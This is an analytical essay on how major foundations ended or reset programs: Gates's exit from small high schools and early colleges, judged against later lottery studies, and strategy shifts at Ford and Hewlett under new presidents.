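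The foundation's limit of 400 students made the shortage worse. Schools receive money for each student, but even a tiny school needs a building and usually a principal. Inland Seas, a charter school with about 120 students, closed in 2010 for financial reasons. The CEO Leadership Academy, with 195, was considering doubling its enrollment. Its board chair, Howard Fuller, said its size was great for education but "a difficult financial model to sustain". Ronald Reagan High School, one of the initiative's successes, grew to more than 1,000 students after the Gates money ended.

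The district added difficulties of its own. It assigned some students to specialized small schools they had not chosen. William Andrekopoulos, the superintendent who had pressed the foundation for the grant, said he had 2,000 students without places and sent them where there was room. He later retired, and a school board member said his successor was less interested in small schools. By 2011 the district also faced large pension and health costs for retired teachers, and the board's president predicted that it would merge some small schools back into large ones. At one December meeting, according to Milwaukee Magazine's *The End of Small High Schools*, the board closed three small high schools, folded others into larger programs, and told another to move for the fourth time in eight years.

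Poor planning explains some of the failures better than money does. In the summer of 2003 the district rushed to open seven schools without TALC's training. It divided North Division High School, academically the worst in the state, into three schools in the same building. Two failed, and by 2011 the district was considering merging the third back into a larger school. Andrekopoulos said that a new school needed about 24 months of training and planning.

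Rondy's article doesn't date most of the 19 closures, so some schools may have closed while the foundation was still funding them. Regardless of the cause, the closures probably harmed students. *Does closing schools close doors?* followed five groups of Milwaukee freshmen and found that high school closings reduced attendance at first and later lowered the chances of graduating and going to college. The study covered the city's public school closings in general, so it doesn't show whether students from small schools fared better or worse than others.

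### The early colleges

The early colleges offer a better comparison because the same funder left them all at about the same time, in states with different policies. The foundation had put $107 million into these schools through 13 intermediaries. Students at the schools take college courses for free, so somebody else has to pay the tuition, and people who haven't finished high school can't get federal student grants.

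In North Carolina and Texas, the states continued to pay, and Zehr reported that support there remained strong. In Georgia, the state university system stopped its funding after two years, and two early colleges closed. A high school in Washington, D.C., had been sending as many as 100 students a year to college courses. After both the Gates money and the city's contribution ended, it could send two or three. In Ohio, state funding for Youngstown State University's early college fell from $751,000 to $65,000 in a year, and the university arranged to hand the school to a community college that could run it more cheaply.

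Delia Pompa, whose organization had been one of the intermediaries, said that a school's survival depended largely on whether the state paid for tuition. The pattern fits that view and suggests that replacement funding mattered more than the exit. But the states that continued to pay may also have had better schools or stronger political support for them. The recession was also straining state budgets, which made this a bad time for any funder to leave.

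### NC New Schools

North Carolina New Schools was an intermediary that trained teachers and coached principals, especially at early colleges. It began in 2003 with a five-year, $11 million Gates grant and eventually received nearly $26 million from the foundation. When that support ended, it replaced the money with $35 million in federal grants, millions more from foundations linked to companies such as Duke Energy, and fees from school districts. In 2015 it expanded into four more states.

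It closed in April 2016. Its 72 employees got one day's notice, according to the Associated Press, and it filed for bankruptcy with debts that exceeded its assets by $1.5 million. It owed more than $950,000 to school districts and schools, most of them poor and rural, partly for training they had paid for but never received.

The News & Observer's *In North Carolina, what happened to New Schools?* (2016) used internal emails and spreadsheets to trace what went wrong. By June 2015 the organization's president, Tony Habit, knew it could face a deficit of $2.1 million on a budget of $10.5 million. It nevertheless moved to a more expensive office while still paying rent on the old one, and spent $600,000 on furniture and equipment. The budget shown to the board had a small surplus, according to Nonprofit Quarterly. Habit said the organization had grown faster than its finance office could handle,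 and later complained in the News & Observer that the newspaper's articles were inaccurate, according to a 2016 post on the blog LadyLiberty1885. According to WRAL's *Local education group to shut down, citing cash flow problems*, a spokeswoman blamed the business model, in which donations and grants subsidized the fees schools paid.

An earlier article in Nonprofit Quarterly (2016) blamed the Gates Foundation too, arguing that its withdrawal "removed the bumper pads". The argument has some merit, because the $20 million federal grant paid only after the organization had done the work, so every expansion required cash up front that a steady foundation grant could have supplied. But the article misdates Gates's speech to 2014, which makes the withdrawal look much closer to the collapse than it was. NC New Schools lasted more than seven years after the 2008 speech and raised more from the federal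 government than it ever received from Gates. Its own overspending and weak oversight better explain the collapse. The schools themselves continued. The state employees who worked on early colleges in the organization's office kept their jobs, and North Carolina opened ten more early colleges and similar schools that fall.

### Networks that survived

Some organizations did well after the reset. The Big Picture Company, which helps start small schools built around students' own interests, received $3.4 million from the Gates Foundation in 2000 and another $9.9 million in 2003, according to Hack Education Data's list of Gates education grants. By early 2010 it had 34 high schools in 17 states, and High Tech High had five in the San Diego area, according to Marshak's *Why Did the Gates Small-High-Schools Program Fail?* (2010). The schools in both networks are mostly public, so tax money pays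 for each student even when a grant to the network ends. High Tech High also had the advantage of being among the models Bill Gates had praised when he promised to keep funding the best ones.

New Visions survived partly by winning money under a later strategy. In 2018 the foundation began a program of about $460 million for networks of schools that work together on shared problems (Education Week, 2018). New Visions for Public Schools announced that it had received $14 million to run one that prepares students for college. By 2025 the foundation's school program had shifted to emphasize math, especially algebra (Fortune, 2025). To stay with this funder from 2000 onward, an organization would have had to take up small schools, then teacher evaluation, then networks, then algebra.

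### Whether the foundation quit too early

Grego believes the foundation gave up far too soon. "They drew a conclusion from some of the very first things that they did," he told Rondy. The dates partly support him. Gates's test-score figures came from the first four years of the work, when many schools were still new, and later research was more favorable, as MDRC's *Small Schools* describes.

Grego's own evidence is weaker. He credits the new schools with helping to raise Milwaukee's graduation rate from 55 percent in 2003 to almost 73 percent in 2008. But suppose the small schools taught one in seven students, as the surviving ones did in 2010, and raised those students' graduation rate from 55 to 100 percent. The citywide rate would have risen by about 6 points, so most of the 18-point increase probably had other causes.

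The foundation answered that size alone had not worked. Gates called the structural changes necessary but insufficient, and argued that the best schools had also raised standards and improved teaching. Marshak, who strongly supports small schools, agrees that simply dividing large ones was a mistake. He accuses the foundation of wasting more than a billion dollars on it against the advice of experienced educators, and then of letting the failures discredit the new schools that worked. That is a little unfair to Gates, who drew the same distinction in the speech and the letter.

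Grego and Gates also judged the schools by different goals. Grego considered a school successful if it kept teenagers from dropping out. Gates wanted models that the whole country would copy and that would prepare most poor students for college. In The Wall Street Journal's *Was the $5 Billion Worth It?* (2011), he said that small schools were "a better deal for the kids who went to them", but that the foundation "didn't see a path to having a big impact". If he was right, the foundation had a good reason to stop starting small schools, but less reason to leave the good ones it had already started without help finding other money.

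Nobody can say how many of the 19 Milwaukee schools would have stayed open if the foundation had kept funding them, because nobody compared them with similar schools whose grants continued. More Gates money might have saved the Learning Laboratory, but it would not have given the North Division schools the planning they missed. Gates money also did not prevent Denver from closing its Manual high school, one of the foundation's best-known disappointments, in 2006, two years before the reset.

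## What controlled studies later found about the abandoned schools

When Bill Gates announced the reset in November 2008, the foundation had one large outside evaluation of its high schools. The most reliable studies came out after it had turned to other work. Their findings were more favorable than the evaluation's, at least for newly created schools.

### The evaluation the foundation had

SRI International and the American Institutes for Research (AIR) began studying the schools in 2001 and eventually collected data from more than 100 of them. *Contrasting Paths to Small-School Reform* (Shear, Means and colleagues, 2008) reported the final results two months before Gates's speech. The researchers surveyed teachers and students, visited schools, collected tenth graders' classwork, and obtained attendance and test records from five districts.

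The studies compared new small schools with large high schools that had similar students. When comparing test scores, they adjusted for each student's eighth-grade scores and background. For large schools that had divided into smaller units, the studies mostly compared results before the division with results two years after it. They compared these schools' test scores, however, with those of undivided schools in the same district.

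| Measure | New small schools | Divided schools |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Higher in three of four districts | No difference |
| Moving up a grade on time | More common in both districts with data | No difference |
| Student engagement | Higher | Fell after the division |
| Quality of English classwork | Higher | Rose after the division |
| Quality of math classwork | No difference | Fell after the division |
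| Test scores | Higher in one district, no difference in three | No difference |

Experienced teachers rated 44 percent of the English classwork from new schools as moderate or better in quality, compared with 29 percent from the large schools. In math, the share was below 20 percent for both groups.

Staff at the divided schools spent much of their first years working out who would teach where and had little time left to improve lessons. Math classes suffered most, with more teacher turnover and long-term substitutes than English classes. One divided school became a large school again after its district stopped supporting the split.

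The evaluation had serious limits. Most of the new schools had yet to graduate their first class, so Shear and colleagues couldn't report graduation or college results. Students had chosen the new schools, so they may have been more motivated than others with the same eighth-grade scores. Some of the comparisons also used few schools. The classwork, for example, came from 12 new schools and eight large ones. Shear and colleagues warned that school reforms usually take more than three years to show results. The study would have run until about 2009, by which time many of the schools had graduated students, but the foundation cut it short.

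Their results also cast doubt on the test-score comparison in Gates's speech, in which most of the small schools scored below their district's average. The foundation had sought out poor and minority students, and in most of the districts with records, its schools enrolled more of them than average. A school whose students arrive behind can teach as well as its neighbors and still score below them. Once Shear and colleagues adjusted for where students started, the new schools matched or beat the large ones. This was better than Gates's comparison suggested, but still disappointing for a foundation that had hoped to transform the American high school.

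### Why small schools crowd both ends of a ranking

A more basic objection is that the case for small schools rested on a statistical mistake. Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, argued that advocates had noticed how many of the best-scoring schools were small and concluded that smallness helped. But small schools would crowd the top of a ranking even if size made no difference, because averages of small groups vary more. The equation in the title is

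standard error of an average = σ ÷ √n

where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores (roughly, how far a typical student is from the average) and n is the number of students.

Suppose that students everywhere score 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, and that all schools are equally good. The average for a school that tests 100 students has a standard error of 100 ÷ 10, or 10 points. For a school that tests 400, the standard error is 100 ÷ 20, or 5 points. About 67 of every 1,000 small schools will average above 515 by luck alone, compared with about one of every 1,000 large schools. A list of schools above 515 would therefore make small schools look much better, but a list of schools below 485 would contain just as many small schools and almost no large ones.

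Wainer and a colleague, Harris Zwerling, found this pattern in Pennsylvania, where 1,662 schools reported fifth-grade reading scores. Six of the 50 highest-scoring schools and nine of the 50 lowest-scoring schools were among the smallest 3 percent. If size didn't matter, each group would be expected to include only one or two of these small schools. Overall, size and scores were unrelated in fifth grade, and larger schools did better in eleventh grade.

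Wainer accused the foundation of spending more than a billion dollars on a theory that didn't account for this equation. He was right that the number of small schools at the top of a ranking is no reason to build more of them. But the foundation had other reasons, including the idea that struggling students go unnoticed in large schools, and the equation doesn't show whether that idea is correct. The eleventh-grade pattern doesn't settle it either, since Pennsylvania's larger high schools may have had more advantaged students. A proper test would compare average results for similar students across many schools.

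### How New York's lotteries work

New York City's admissions system made such a test possible. Each eighth grader ranks up to 12 high schools, and a computer matches students to schools. Many small schools give some applicants priority. The Bronx Theatre High School, for instance, gave first priority to Bronx students who had attended an information session, then to other New Yorkers who had. When a priority group has more applicants than the school has seats left, the computer uses random numbers to choose among them.

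Among students with the same priority at the same school, lottery winners and losers should be alike on average, including in motivation, which researchers can't easily measure. If the winners later graduate more often, the school is the likely cause.

Not every lottery winner attends the small school, and some losers get into one by other means, so researchers have to adjust the results to estimate the effect of attending. Suppose winning raises a student's chance of attending a small school by 40 percentage points and of graduating by 4. If winning affects graduation only through attendance, attending raises the chance of graduating by 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 points, for students whose choice of school depended on the lottery.

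The lottery method can't measure the least popular small schools, because schools with empty seats hold no lottery. It also leaves out students with disabilities who need separate classes, because the city places them through a different process. Students who lost the lotteries attended about 200 other high schools across the city, according to MDRC, the nonprofit research organization that ran the largest lottery study. The results therefore compare small schools with the other schools open to students at the time, not with the failing schools that the city had closed to make room for the small ones.

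### What the lotteries showed

MDRC published its first report in June 2010, 19 months after Gates's speech. It covered 105 of the city's 123 new small schools that admitted students regardless of their grades, according to MDRC's *Sustained Positive Effects on Graduation Rates*. Students did better at the small schools than at the larger ones. *Study Finds Success in NYC's 'Small Schools'* (Viadero, 2010) reported that reformers and philanthropists had by then "largely turned their back" on the idea of small schools.

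Further reports followed in 2012 and 2013. MDRC's *New Findings Show New York City's Small High Schools Boost College Enrollment* (2014) added a fourth class of students and found a graduation rate of 71.6 percent for small schools, 9.4 points higher than the comparison group's 62.2 percent. Nearly all the additional graduates earned Regents diplomas, which require passing state exams. The share of students who graduated on time and entered college the next year rose by 8.4 points, to 49 percent, and college enrollment among Black male students rose by 11.3 points.

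The small schools also spent 14 to 16 percent less per graduate, largely because more students graduated and fewer needed a fifth year. Spending per student was similar to that of other schools, but that comparison left out philanthropic money, according to Chalkbeat's *New York City's experiment with small high schools*. Including that money would probably not change much, since start-up grants of around $400,000 were small compared with the schools' regular budgets, which averaged about $6.2 million for direct services.

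The results after high school were more mixed. In January 2026, MDRC's *Long-Term Findings Show New York City's Small High Schools Boost Postsecondary Enrollment* reported on 16,000 students who had started high school between 2005 and 2008, tracked for six years after they were due to graduate. The small schools raised immediate college enrollment by 9.5 percentage points and the share of students who earned a four-year degree by 2.5 points. They had no effect on employment or earnings.

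Almost 15 percent of the small-school students earned a four-year degree, compared with 12 percent of the others, according to FutureEd's *Small Schools' Long-Term Effects on Student Outcomes*. About 10 percent of each group earned a two-year degree. So for every four additional students who started college, roughly one additional student earned a four-year degree. Some of the other three may have been left with debt and no degree, a risk Chalkbeat raised when it reported MDRC's earlier results.

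MDRC notes that many of the students were still in college when the follow-up ended, so effects on earnings could still appear. *Improving High School Math Outcomes* (Shih, Unterman and Nash, 2026) found that the small schools helped more in math for students who arrived already good at it. Most students who arrived behind in math continued to struggle.

### Who paid for the study, and who checked it

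The Gates Foundation funded most of MDRC's study. Networks of small schools had asked for an evaluation, and MDRC then approached the foundation for the money. The networks and the foundation both had an interest in a favorable result, though it was also awkward for the foundation, which had already changed strategy. MDRC says it did the analysis independently. The federal What Works Clearinghouse, which grades education research, gave the study its highest rating.

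A second team provided a better safeguard by studying the same lotteries with different methods and without Gates money. *Small High Schools and Student Achievement* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Hu and Pathak, 2013) covered 108 of 151 small-school programs and found that attending one raised the graduation rate by more than 9 percentage points, almost the same as MDRC's estimate. Scores rose on all five of the main state exams, and college enrollment rose substantially. Students were also about 9 percentage points more likely to qualify for college without remedial classes in reading and writing, but they were no more likely to avoid remedial math, and their SAT scores didn't improve.

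Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also checked whether schools had inflated their results. City auditors had listed 60 high schools with suspicious patterns in exam scores or course credits, and 19 of them were among the new small schools. When the researchers dropped the listed schools from their sample, the effect on graduation was slightly larger, at 10 points. The gain in English scores shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

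It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from size. Lottery winners attended schools with about 440 students, while similar students who lost attended schools with about 2,250. Class sizes were much the same, so smaller classes don't explain the results. But the winners' classmates had better eighth-grade scores, by about a fifth of a standard deviation in math, and the small schools had more freedom to choose what to teach. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues think size mattered most because the results were similar across intermediaries with different approaches. That is reasonable evidence, but all the intermediaries had the same start-up support and city policies.

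The reform could also have affected the schools that the lottery losers attended. FutureEd notes that enrollment in the remaining large schools rose as the city phased out the old ones, and many became overcrowded. If overcrowding held the losers back, comparing them with the winners overstates how much small schools helped. But Stiefel, Wiswall and colleagues found in *Does Small High School Reform Lift Urban Districts?* that results improved across the city, and not only because of the small schools. It therefore seems unlikely that the winners' measured gains came mainly from harm to the losers.

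### Chicago

New York was the most favorable case, so evidence from elsewhere matters. Chicago opened 22 small high schools between 2002 and 2006 with support from the Gates Foundation and others. The schools held no lotteries that researchers could use, so *The impact of Chicago's small high school initiative* (Barrow, Schanzenbach and Claessens, 2015) relied on how far students lived from each school.

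Barrow and colleagues compared students from the same neighborhoods who lived at different distances from a small school. Living a mile closer made a student about 5 percentage points more likely to attend one. The researchers assumed that students living slightly closer were otherwise no more likely to graduate, which is less reliable than assigning students by lottery. Distance was unrelated to eighth-grade math scores but slightly related to reading scores and race, so they had to adjust for both. The results held when they left out families who had recently moved, which makes it less likely that the results were due to ambitious parents moving near the schools.

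In the model with the most detailed neighborhood controls, attending a small school raised on-time graduation by 20 percentage points, from a base of 48 percent. With the margin of error, the gain could be anywhere from about 8 to 32 points. Two simpler models gave gains of 7 and 9 points, neither statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Test scores didn't improve, and scores on the math section of the ACT, a college admissions test, may have fallen.

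Chicago also had both new small schools and small schools made by dividing larger ones. The new schools raised graduation within five years by 21 percentage points. The divided schools kept some students enrolled during the first few years but had no effect on graduation, and by the time of the study Chicago had closed or re-merged all but one of them. These estimates are imprecise, and an earlier Chicago study by Sporte and de la Torre found similar effects for both kinds. But Shear and colleagues had found the same contrast using different methods and different schools.

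### What the foundation did instead

After 2008 the foundation concentrated on teaching. In 2009 it began a program to change how three school districts and four charter networks recruited, kept and rewarded teachers, and spent more than $200 million on it. It chose RAND, a research organization, to evaluate the program from the start. Bach (2018), in *The Gates Foundation Spent Millions to Improve Teacher Effectiveness*, reports that RAND compared these schools with others outside the program and found little difference by 2015 in how much students learned, how many dropped out or how many had good teachers. Gates had said in 2017 that the foundation would stop investing directly in teacher evaluation.

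The foundation left a program that was raising graduation rates in New York for one that achieved little. The comparison is a little unfair, because changing how a whole district manages its teachers is harder than opening schools for students who want to attend them. The foundation also could not have made this comparison in 2008, because neither set of results existed yet.

### Did Gates drop something that worked?

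New schools in New York raised graduation and college enrollment rates by close to 10 percentage points each, and two teams found similar effects. The new schools in Chicago probably raised graduation rates too. The foundation had also paid to divide existing schools, but there is little evidence that this helped their students for long.

It is also unclear whether New York's success would have spread. Small schools in Baltimore and Oakland also used Gates money, and FutureEd describes their results as not encouraging. Joel Klein, who ran New York's schools at the time, says that other cities divided large schools without building new cultures. In New York, school founders had to compete for approval, most schools opened with one grade and added another each year, and the teachers' union helped with hiring. Rick Hess of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that the enthusiasm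 and expert help behind a pilot program are hard to reproduce.

Gates already knew in 2008 that New York's small schools were graduating more students, and the 18-point advantage he cited in his speech was about twice what the lottery studies later found. Those studies do challenge the speech on college readiness. Gates had compared the schools' graduates with the city's other students, but many of the graduates had started high school behind. Compared with similar students who lost the lottery, they were more likely to enroll in college and less likely to need remedial English.

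The strongest argument for leaving was cost. *Gates Foundation Follies (Part 1)* (2011), on Jay P. Greene's Blog, points out that school districts were spending over $600 billion a year, while the Gates Foundation could spend only a couple of hundred million on education, far too little to reform the system one school at a time. Bill Gates gave a similar reason in 2017, according to Chalkbeat, saying that closing and replacing schools was too expensive and too politically difficult.

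A rough calculation suggests that the financial cost to the foundation was reasonable, at least in New York. It spent about $150 million there on some 140 schools, each with around 100 students per grade, or about 14,000 students per grade in total. If all the schools did as well as those with lotteries, they would produce about 1,300 additional graduates a year. Over ten years, the foundation would have spent roughly $11,000 per additional graduate. That figure leaves out what the city and other funders spent, and nobody has tested whether the schools stayed as effective for that long. It also doesn't reflect the political difficulty of closing large high schools, which a foundation can't take on for a city. In New York, closing them took a determined mayor and chancellor, and few other cities had both.

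The lotteries measure how much the schools helped their students. Measuring how much the foundation's exit hurt the schools would require comparing schools that lost their Gates money with similar ones that kept it, which the lotteries can't do. Closures give only a rough idea of the harm. By 2013, 13 of the 151 small-school programs that Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues identified in New York had closed, while Milwaukee had lost 19 of its 42 schools by early 2011. The two cities differed in many ways, but New York's small schools had the advantage of a district that wanted them and paid their running costs.

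## New presidents and new strategies at Ford and Hewlett

Bill Gates backed small high schools and later decided to stop funding them, but at foundations whose founders have died, a strategy reset often comes from a new president who had no part in choosing the old strategy. Outsiders then struggle to tell whether the foundation dropped a program because it wasn't working or because the new president had other interests. The Ford Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard set up in 1966, have each had two new presidents since 2012.

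### Ford's turn to inequality

Darren Walker became president of Ford in 2013 and spent two years on a new strategy. In June 2015 he announced that all the foundation's work would aim to reduce inequality, and in November he explained what that meant for grantees. Ford's 35 initiatives became 15 "lines of work". The foundation had about 4,000 active grants and expected to cut that number by about 800, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Ford Foundation Spells Out Cuts to Make Way for Its Shift* (2015).

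Ford stopped funding work on LGBT rights in the United States, on which it had spent $67 million in ten years, but continued to fund it abroad. It also stopped funding microfinance, which provides small loans to poor people, and conditional cash transfers in Latin America, which pay poor families that meet conditions such as keeping their children in school. It ended American programs on longer school days, arts spaces and religion in public life.

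In a letter on the Ford Foundation's website, Walker wrote that the foundation had judged its work by three criteria: how central the work was to inequality, how much progress grantees had made toward their goals, and how much other philanthropic money was available. Progress could count against a program, so grantees could not have saved their funding by doing better work in areas Ford was leaving that had "seen measurable progress" or attracted new donors. Walker's main example was LGBT rights.

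The criterion about inequality made sense only once Ford had chosen its new goal. An earlier Ford message had listed microfinance among the pioneering movements its money had helped to start. Nothing in the November letter suggests that microfinance had since failed. Walker may have thought it did less to reduce inequality than other work, or that other donors could now pay for it.

Walker told The Chronicle that Ford had already notified the grantees it was dropping and was making final grants to "a number" of them, which implies that others got none. The article doesn't say how much notice they got or how large the final grants were. Ford announced its cuts by field and did not name the organizations, so it is hard to trace how those grantees fared. The American LGBT groups probably had the best chance of replacing the money, since Ford left that field partly because other donors had entered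 it.

The organizations that benefited are easier to identify. Ford promised $1 billion over five years to BUILD (Building Institutions and Networks), which gave social justice organizations five-year grants they could largely spend as they liked. It later added another $1 billion. BUILD supported 574 organizations in 47 countries, with grants from about $2 million to more than $10 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *$2 Billion Later, Ford Scraps Its Institution-Building Program* (2025). Ford also raised the overhead it allowed on project grants from 10 to 20 percent. By Walker's account, general operating support rose from 20 percent of Ford's grants when he arrived to 80 percent when he left.

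One BUILD grantee was the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for better pay and unemployment benefits. Its funding used to arrive during recessions and dwindle when jobs were plentiful. Its first BUILD grant was $12 million over five years, more than its annual budget. Its president, Rebecca Dixon, used the money to add staff, including fundraisers and its first human resources team. With help from other foundations, the organization's assets grew from less than $14 million in 2016 to more than $26 million in 2024. Dixon said Ford's program officers began preparing her for the end of the funding as soon as the first grant arrived.

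Nonprofit Quarterly welcomed Ford's BUILD program in 2015 but worried that it might favor large institutions and intermediaries. Ford's staff chose grantees from organizations the foundation already funded, so those it had just dropped were unlikely to benefit.

Walker's arrival explains the 2015 reset better than any evidence about the programs. Evaluation Roundtable's (2025) teaching case on Ford describes how Walker turned the foundation toward inequality when he became president. His letter cites no evaluation showing that the dropped programs had failed. Walker's predecessor, Luis Ubiñas, had also announced new strategies after a year-long review, according to Grantmakers in the Arts' *Ford Foundation Announces New Grantmaking Strategies*.

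Walker was probably not the only cause of the reset. Inequality was already a major political topic, and other foundations were turning to it as well. The trustees may also have wanted a change before they hired him. Inside Philanthropy's *Big Ideas, Big Giving* (2023) says that boards often hire foundation presidents "to make new things happen". When they do, the appointment is partly a result of the board's wish for a reset.

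### The Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative

Hewlett's most disputed exit involved much less money, but the participants argued about it in public. In 2006, under its president Paul Brest, the foundation began the Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative to get ordinary donors to pay more attention to evidence. Individuals were giving about $200 billion a year to American nonprofits, mostly out of loyalty, personal connections or faith. By its own account, the foundation wanted good information about nonprofits' performance to influence 10 percent of that money, or $20 billion, by 2015.

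Hewlett funded organizations that publish such information. GuideStar, which collects data on nonprofits, received $3.6 million from 2007 onward. Charity Navigator, which rates them, received $575,000, and GiveWell, which recommends a few highly effective charities, received $500,000 over five years. The whole initiative cost $12 million over eight years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Ends Effort to Get Donors to Make Dispassionate Choices on Giving* (2014). To reach its goal, Hewlett would have had to influence more than $1,600 of donations a year for every dollar it spent.

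In 2010 the consultancy Hope Consulting published *Money for Good*, a study of how Americans choose charities. It found that 85 percent of people called a charity's performance very important, but only 35 percent did any research before giving, and 2 or 3 percent, depending on the account, gave based on how charities compared with one another. In 2012 Arabella Advisors evaluated the initiative. Hewlett summed up the result by saying its grants "have not made much of a dent" in these habits.

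Hewlett's leadership changed at about the same time. Larry Kramer replaced Brest as president in late 2012. Fay Twersky became the first director of a new group that oversaw Hewlett's grants on philanthropy, and a new program officer replaced Jacob Harold, who went on to run GuideStar. The new team reviewed the initiative, took its findings to the board in November 2013 and announced in early 2014 that the initiative would end.

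Kramer defended the decision in a letter to The Chronicle, which the Hewlett Foundation also published. He argued that effective philanthropy means choosing a goal and moving the money elsewhere if the goal is out of reach. He wrote that the strategy, which had been "untested and risky", had failed but the grantees had not, and that Hewlett might fund some of them again under another strategy.

### Schambra's argument

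William Schambra, who ran a center on philanthropy at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, did not believe this explanation. His argument in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Hewlett Foundation Should Be More Open About Shuttered Program* (2014) runs as follows:

1. In 2010 *Money for Good* found that only 3 percent of donors gave according to nonprofits' relative performance, and that changing this would be difficult.
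2. Hewlett carried on anyway. In 2011 it began helping Charity Navigator add results to its ratings. Charity Navigator's president, Ken Berger, reported that Brest was still calling this the most important work in the nonprofit sector in 2012.
3. In 2014 Hewlett ended the initiative and presented the 2010 study as its key evidence.
4. The same findings can't explain both decisions, so something else must have changed. Brest had left, and Kramer had different interests.

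Schambra concluded that Hewlett was using the language of evidence to hide an ordinary change of leadership. He did not regret the program's end, because he thought donors' personal reasons for giving were good for civil society. William Dietel, a former president of the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, had also suggested that Kramer's appointment might explain the decision.

The argument is weakest in the step from the third premise to the fourth. *Money for Good* described how donors behaved in 2010, when Hewlett still had five years to change them. A low figure at that stage was a reason to expect the work to be hard, and Brest liked risky projects. The figure became a reason to stop once further years of grants had made little difference. Twersky made this argument in a letter that the Hewlett Foundation summarized, citing the extra years of experience and the Arabella evaluation. That evaluation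 probably began before Kramer arrived, since Brest did not leave until late 2012.

Schambra called the published version of the evaluation "severely redacted and ambiguous". If he was right, outsiders had to rely on Hewlett's account of much of what it found. But Brest had also changed his mind, saying in Hewlett's video about the decision that any effect on the goal was not "discernable or measurable". Schambra found this reversal suspicious, though Brest may simply have accepted the results. He no longer ran the foundation and had good reason to defend a program he had started.

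Twersky flatly denied that the change of president explained the decision. She told Caroline Hartnell of Alliance magazine that she had led the analysis and made the recommendation herself, and that the budget for grants on philanthropy had stayed intact. Her account is better evidence that Kramer didn't drive the decision than that turnover played no part in it, because Twersky was new as well. She wrote in her letter that "a whole new team" had used its arrival to take a fresh look. Brest's team might have read the same evaluation and decided to try something else.

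Hewlett's new team also reviewed its other strategy for philanthropy, which paid for research and advice for foundations, and kept the program after a favorable evaluation in 2013. This is Hewlett's best evidence that its president had not simply lost interest in Brest's favorite subject, since he would then probably have cut both programs. But Hewlett judged the marketplace initiative by whether donors changed their behavior, while the research program's favorable evaluation was based mostly on the quality of what grantees produced and distributed. Twersky admitted that Hewlett still knew little about how foundations were using the research.

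### GiveWell's view

GiveWell, from which the AI safety funder Open Philanthropy later grew, agreed with neither side. In *Thoughts on the end of Hewlett's Nonprofit Marketplace Initiative*, it wrote that its first Hewlett grant, $100,000 in 2008, had been crucial. At the time, GiveWell was little known, had made a serious mistake and wasn't sure it could raise enough money to continue. It expected to influence so many donations that its growth alone would justify the $12 million Hewlett had spent on the initiative.

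GiveWell nevertheless thought that Hewlett might have been right to stop. It objected to the goal of reaching 10 percent of giving, which it considered unrealistic and unnecessary, and preferred to look for the small group of donors who already cared about evidence. A program can miss a huge target and still be worth far more than it cost, but whether to continue it depends on what the next grants would achieve, not on what the first ones did. By 2014 GiveWell expected revenue of more than $1.5 million a year, so another $100,000 from Hewlett would have mattered much less than the same amount had in 2008.

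Lindsay Louie, who had replaced Harold as program officer, replied in the comments that the 10 percent target might well have been unrealistic, but that Hewlett stopped because it had seen no sign of any progress toward it. She answered the complaint about the size of the target, but not the claim that GiveWell's success had already repaid the money.

GiveWell gave a specific account of Hewlett's exit, although it had reasons to be polite because it hoped for more Hewlett money, as it acknowledged. It said Hewlett told it well before the public announcement, answered its questions and renewed its two-year grant as a final one. GiveWell understood that other grantees got similar treatment. Its co-founder Elie Hassenfeld expected donors to replace the money and called the loss "market testing". Berger, however, feared that Hewlett's departure would speed up a decline in other foundations' support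 for measuring nonprofits' performance.

### Ford ends a program that worked

The marketplace initiative had weak results, and the foundation behind it lost its president at about the same time, so either could explain why the initiative ended. BUILD is more revealing because its results were good. Several rounds of independent studies commissioned by Ford had praised the program. Ford still decided against another round of grants shortly before Heather Gerken, formerly dean of Yale Law School, took over as president in November 2025. Walker said one purpose was to "create the space for her" to decide what came next.

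Pia Infante of the Trust Based Philanthropy Project, which had received a one-year grant through BUILD, heard secondhand that the program was ending. Kris Putnam-Walkerly, a consultant to foundations, asked why Ford was dropping a program that Ford itself said worked. Walker replied, in effect, that BUILD had served its purpose by changing how the whole foundation made grants.

BUILD's grantees kept the money Ford had already promised, including $130 million not yet paid out, according to Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over but its influence isn't* (2025). Through a transition program, grantees could receive a grant from another part of Ford or a tie-off grant. But Camille Emefa Acey, who advises organizations on closing, told Devex that it wasn't clear whom former BUILD grantees should now call.

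A year later, in November 2026, Ford adopted much of BUILD's approach for all its programs. It announced that at least half of its program grantmaking budget would go to general operating support lasting three to five years. From 2028 it will also spend 5 percent of the program budget on strengthening grantees as organizations. This supports Walker's claim that BUILD had changed the foundation. The new minimum is hard to compare with his figure of 80 percent, which also counted one-year grants.

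Gerken announced her own strategy on October 22, 2026. Ford will organize its grants around seven programs: democratic government, inclusive economies, trustworthy information, public safety, gender equality, global cooperation and racial justice. Other programs will eventually end. Nick Turner, who oversees Ford's programs, said it was "too early to say" which of more than 2,300 grantees would lose money, according to Pollard (2026), in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*. From January 2027, three temporary units will look after existing grants while Ford moves to the new programs. Gerken said pausing grants "would be a sin", and Ford expects to make about $700 million in grants that year.

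Lake (2026) reports in *The $18 billion Ford Foundation is getting its biggest overhaul since 2015* that Gerken calls the strategy "an evolution, not a revolution". In her first message as president, the Ford Foundation's *The urgent work of our moment*, she wrote that Ford would change "not because the foundation's leadership has changed, but because the world has". The Trump administration was indeed withholding money from nonprofits and threatening to investigate them, and other large foundations were also spending more on democracy. But Walker's presidency included Donald Trump's first term and a pandemic, and Ford made no overhaul of this size between 2015 and 2026. Gerken's appointment therefore better explains why Ford reconsidered everything in 2026, though new circumstances may explain why she chose democracy.

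### Hewlett's Cyber Initiative

A foundation can also decide in advance when to leave a field. In 2014 the Hewlett Foundation began a program to build up cyber policy, the study of how governments and companies should handle computer security, privacy and related problems. It first announced $20 million over five years, then renewed the program in 2017. It eventually spent $163.6 million over ten years, including 344 grants, and closed the program on schedule at the end of 2023.

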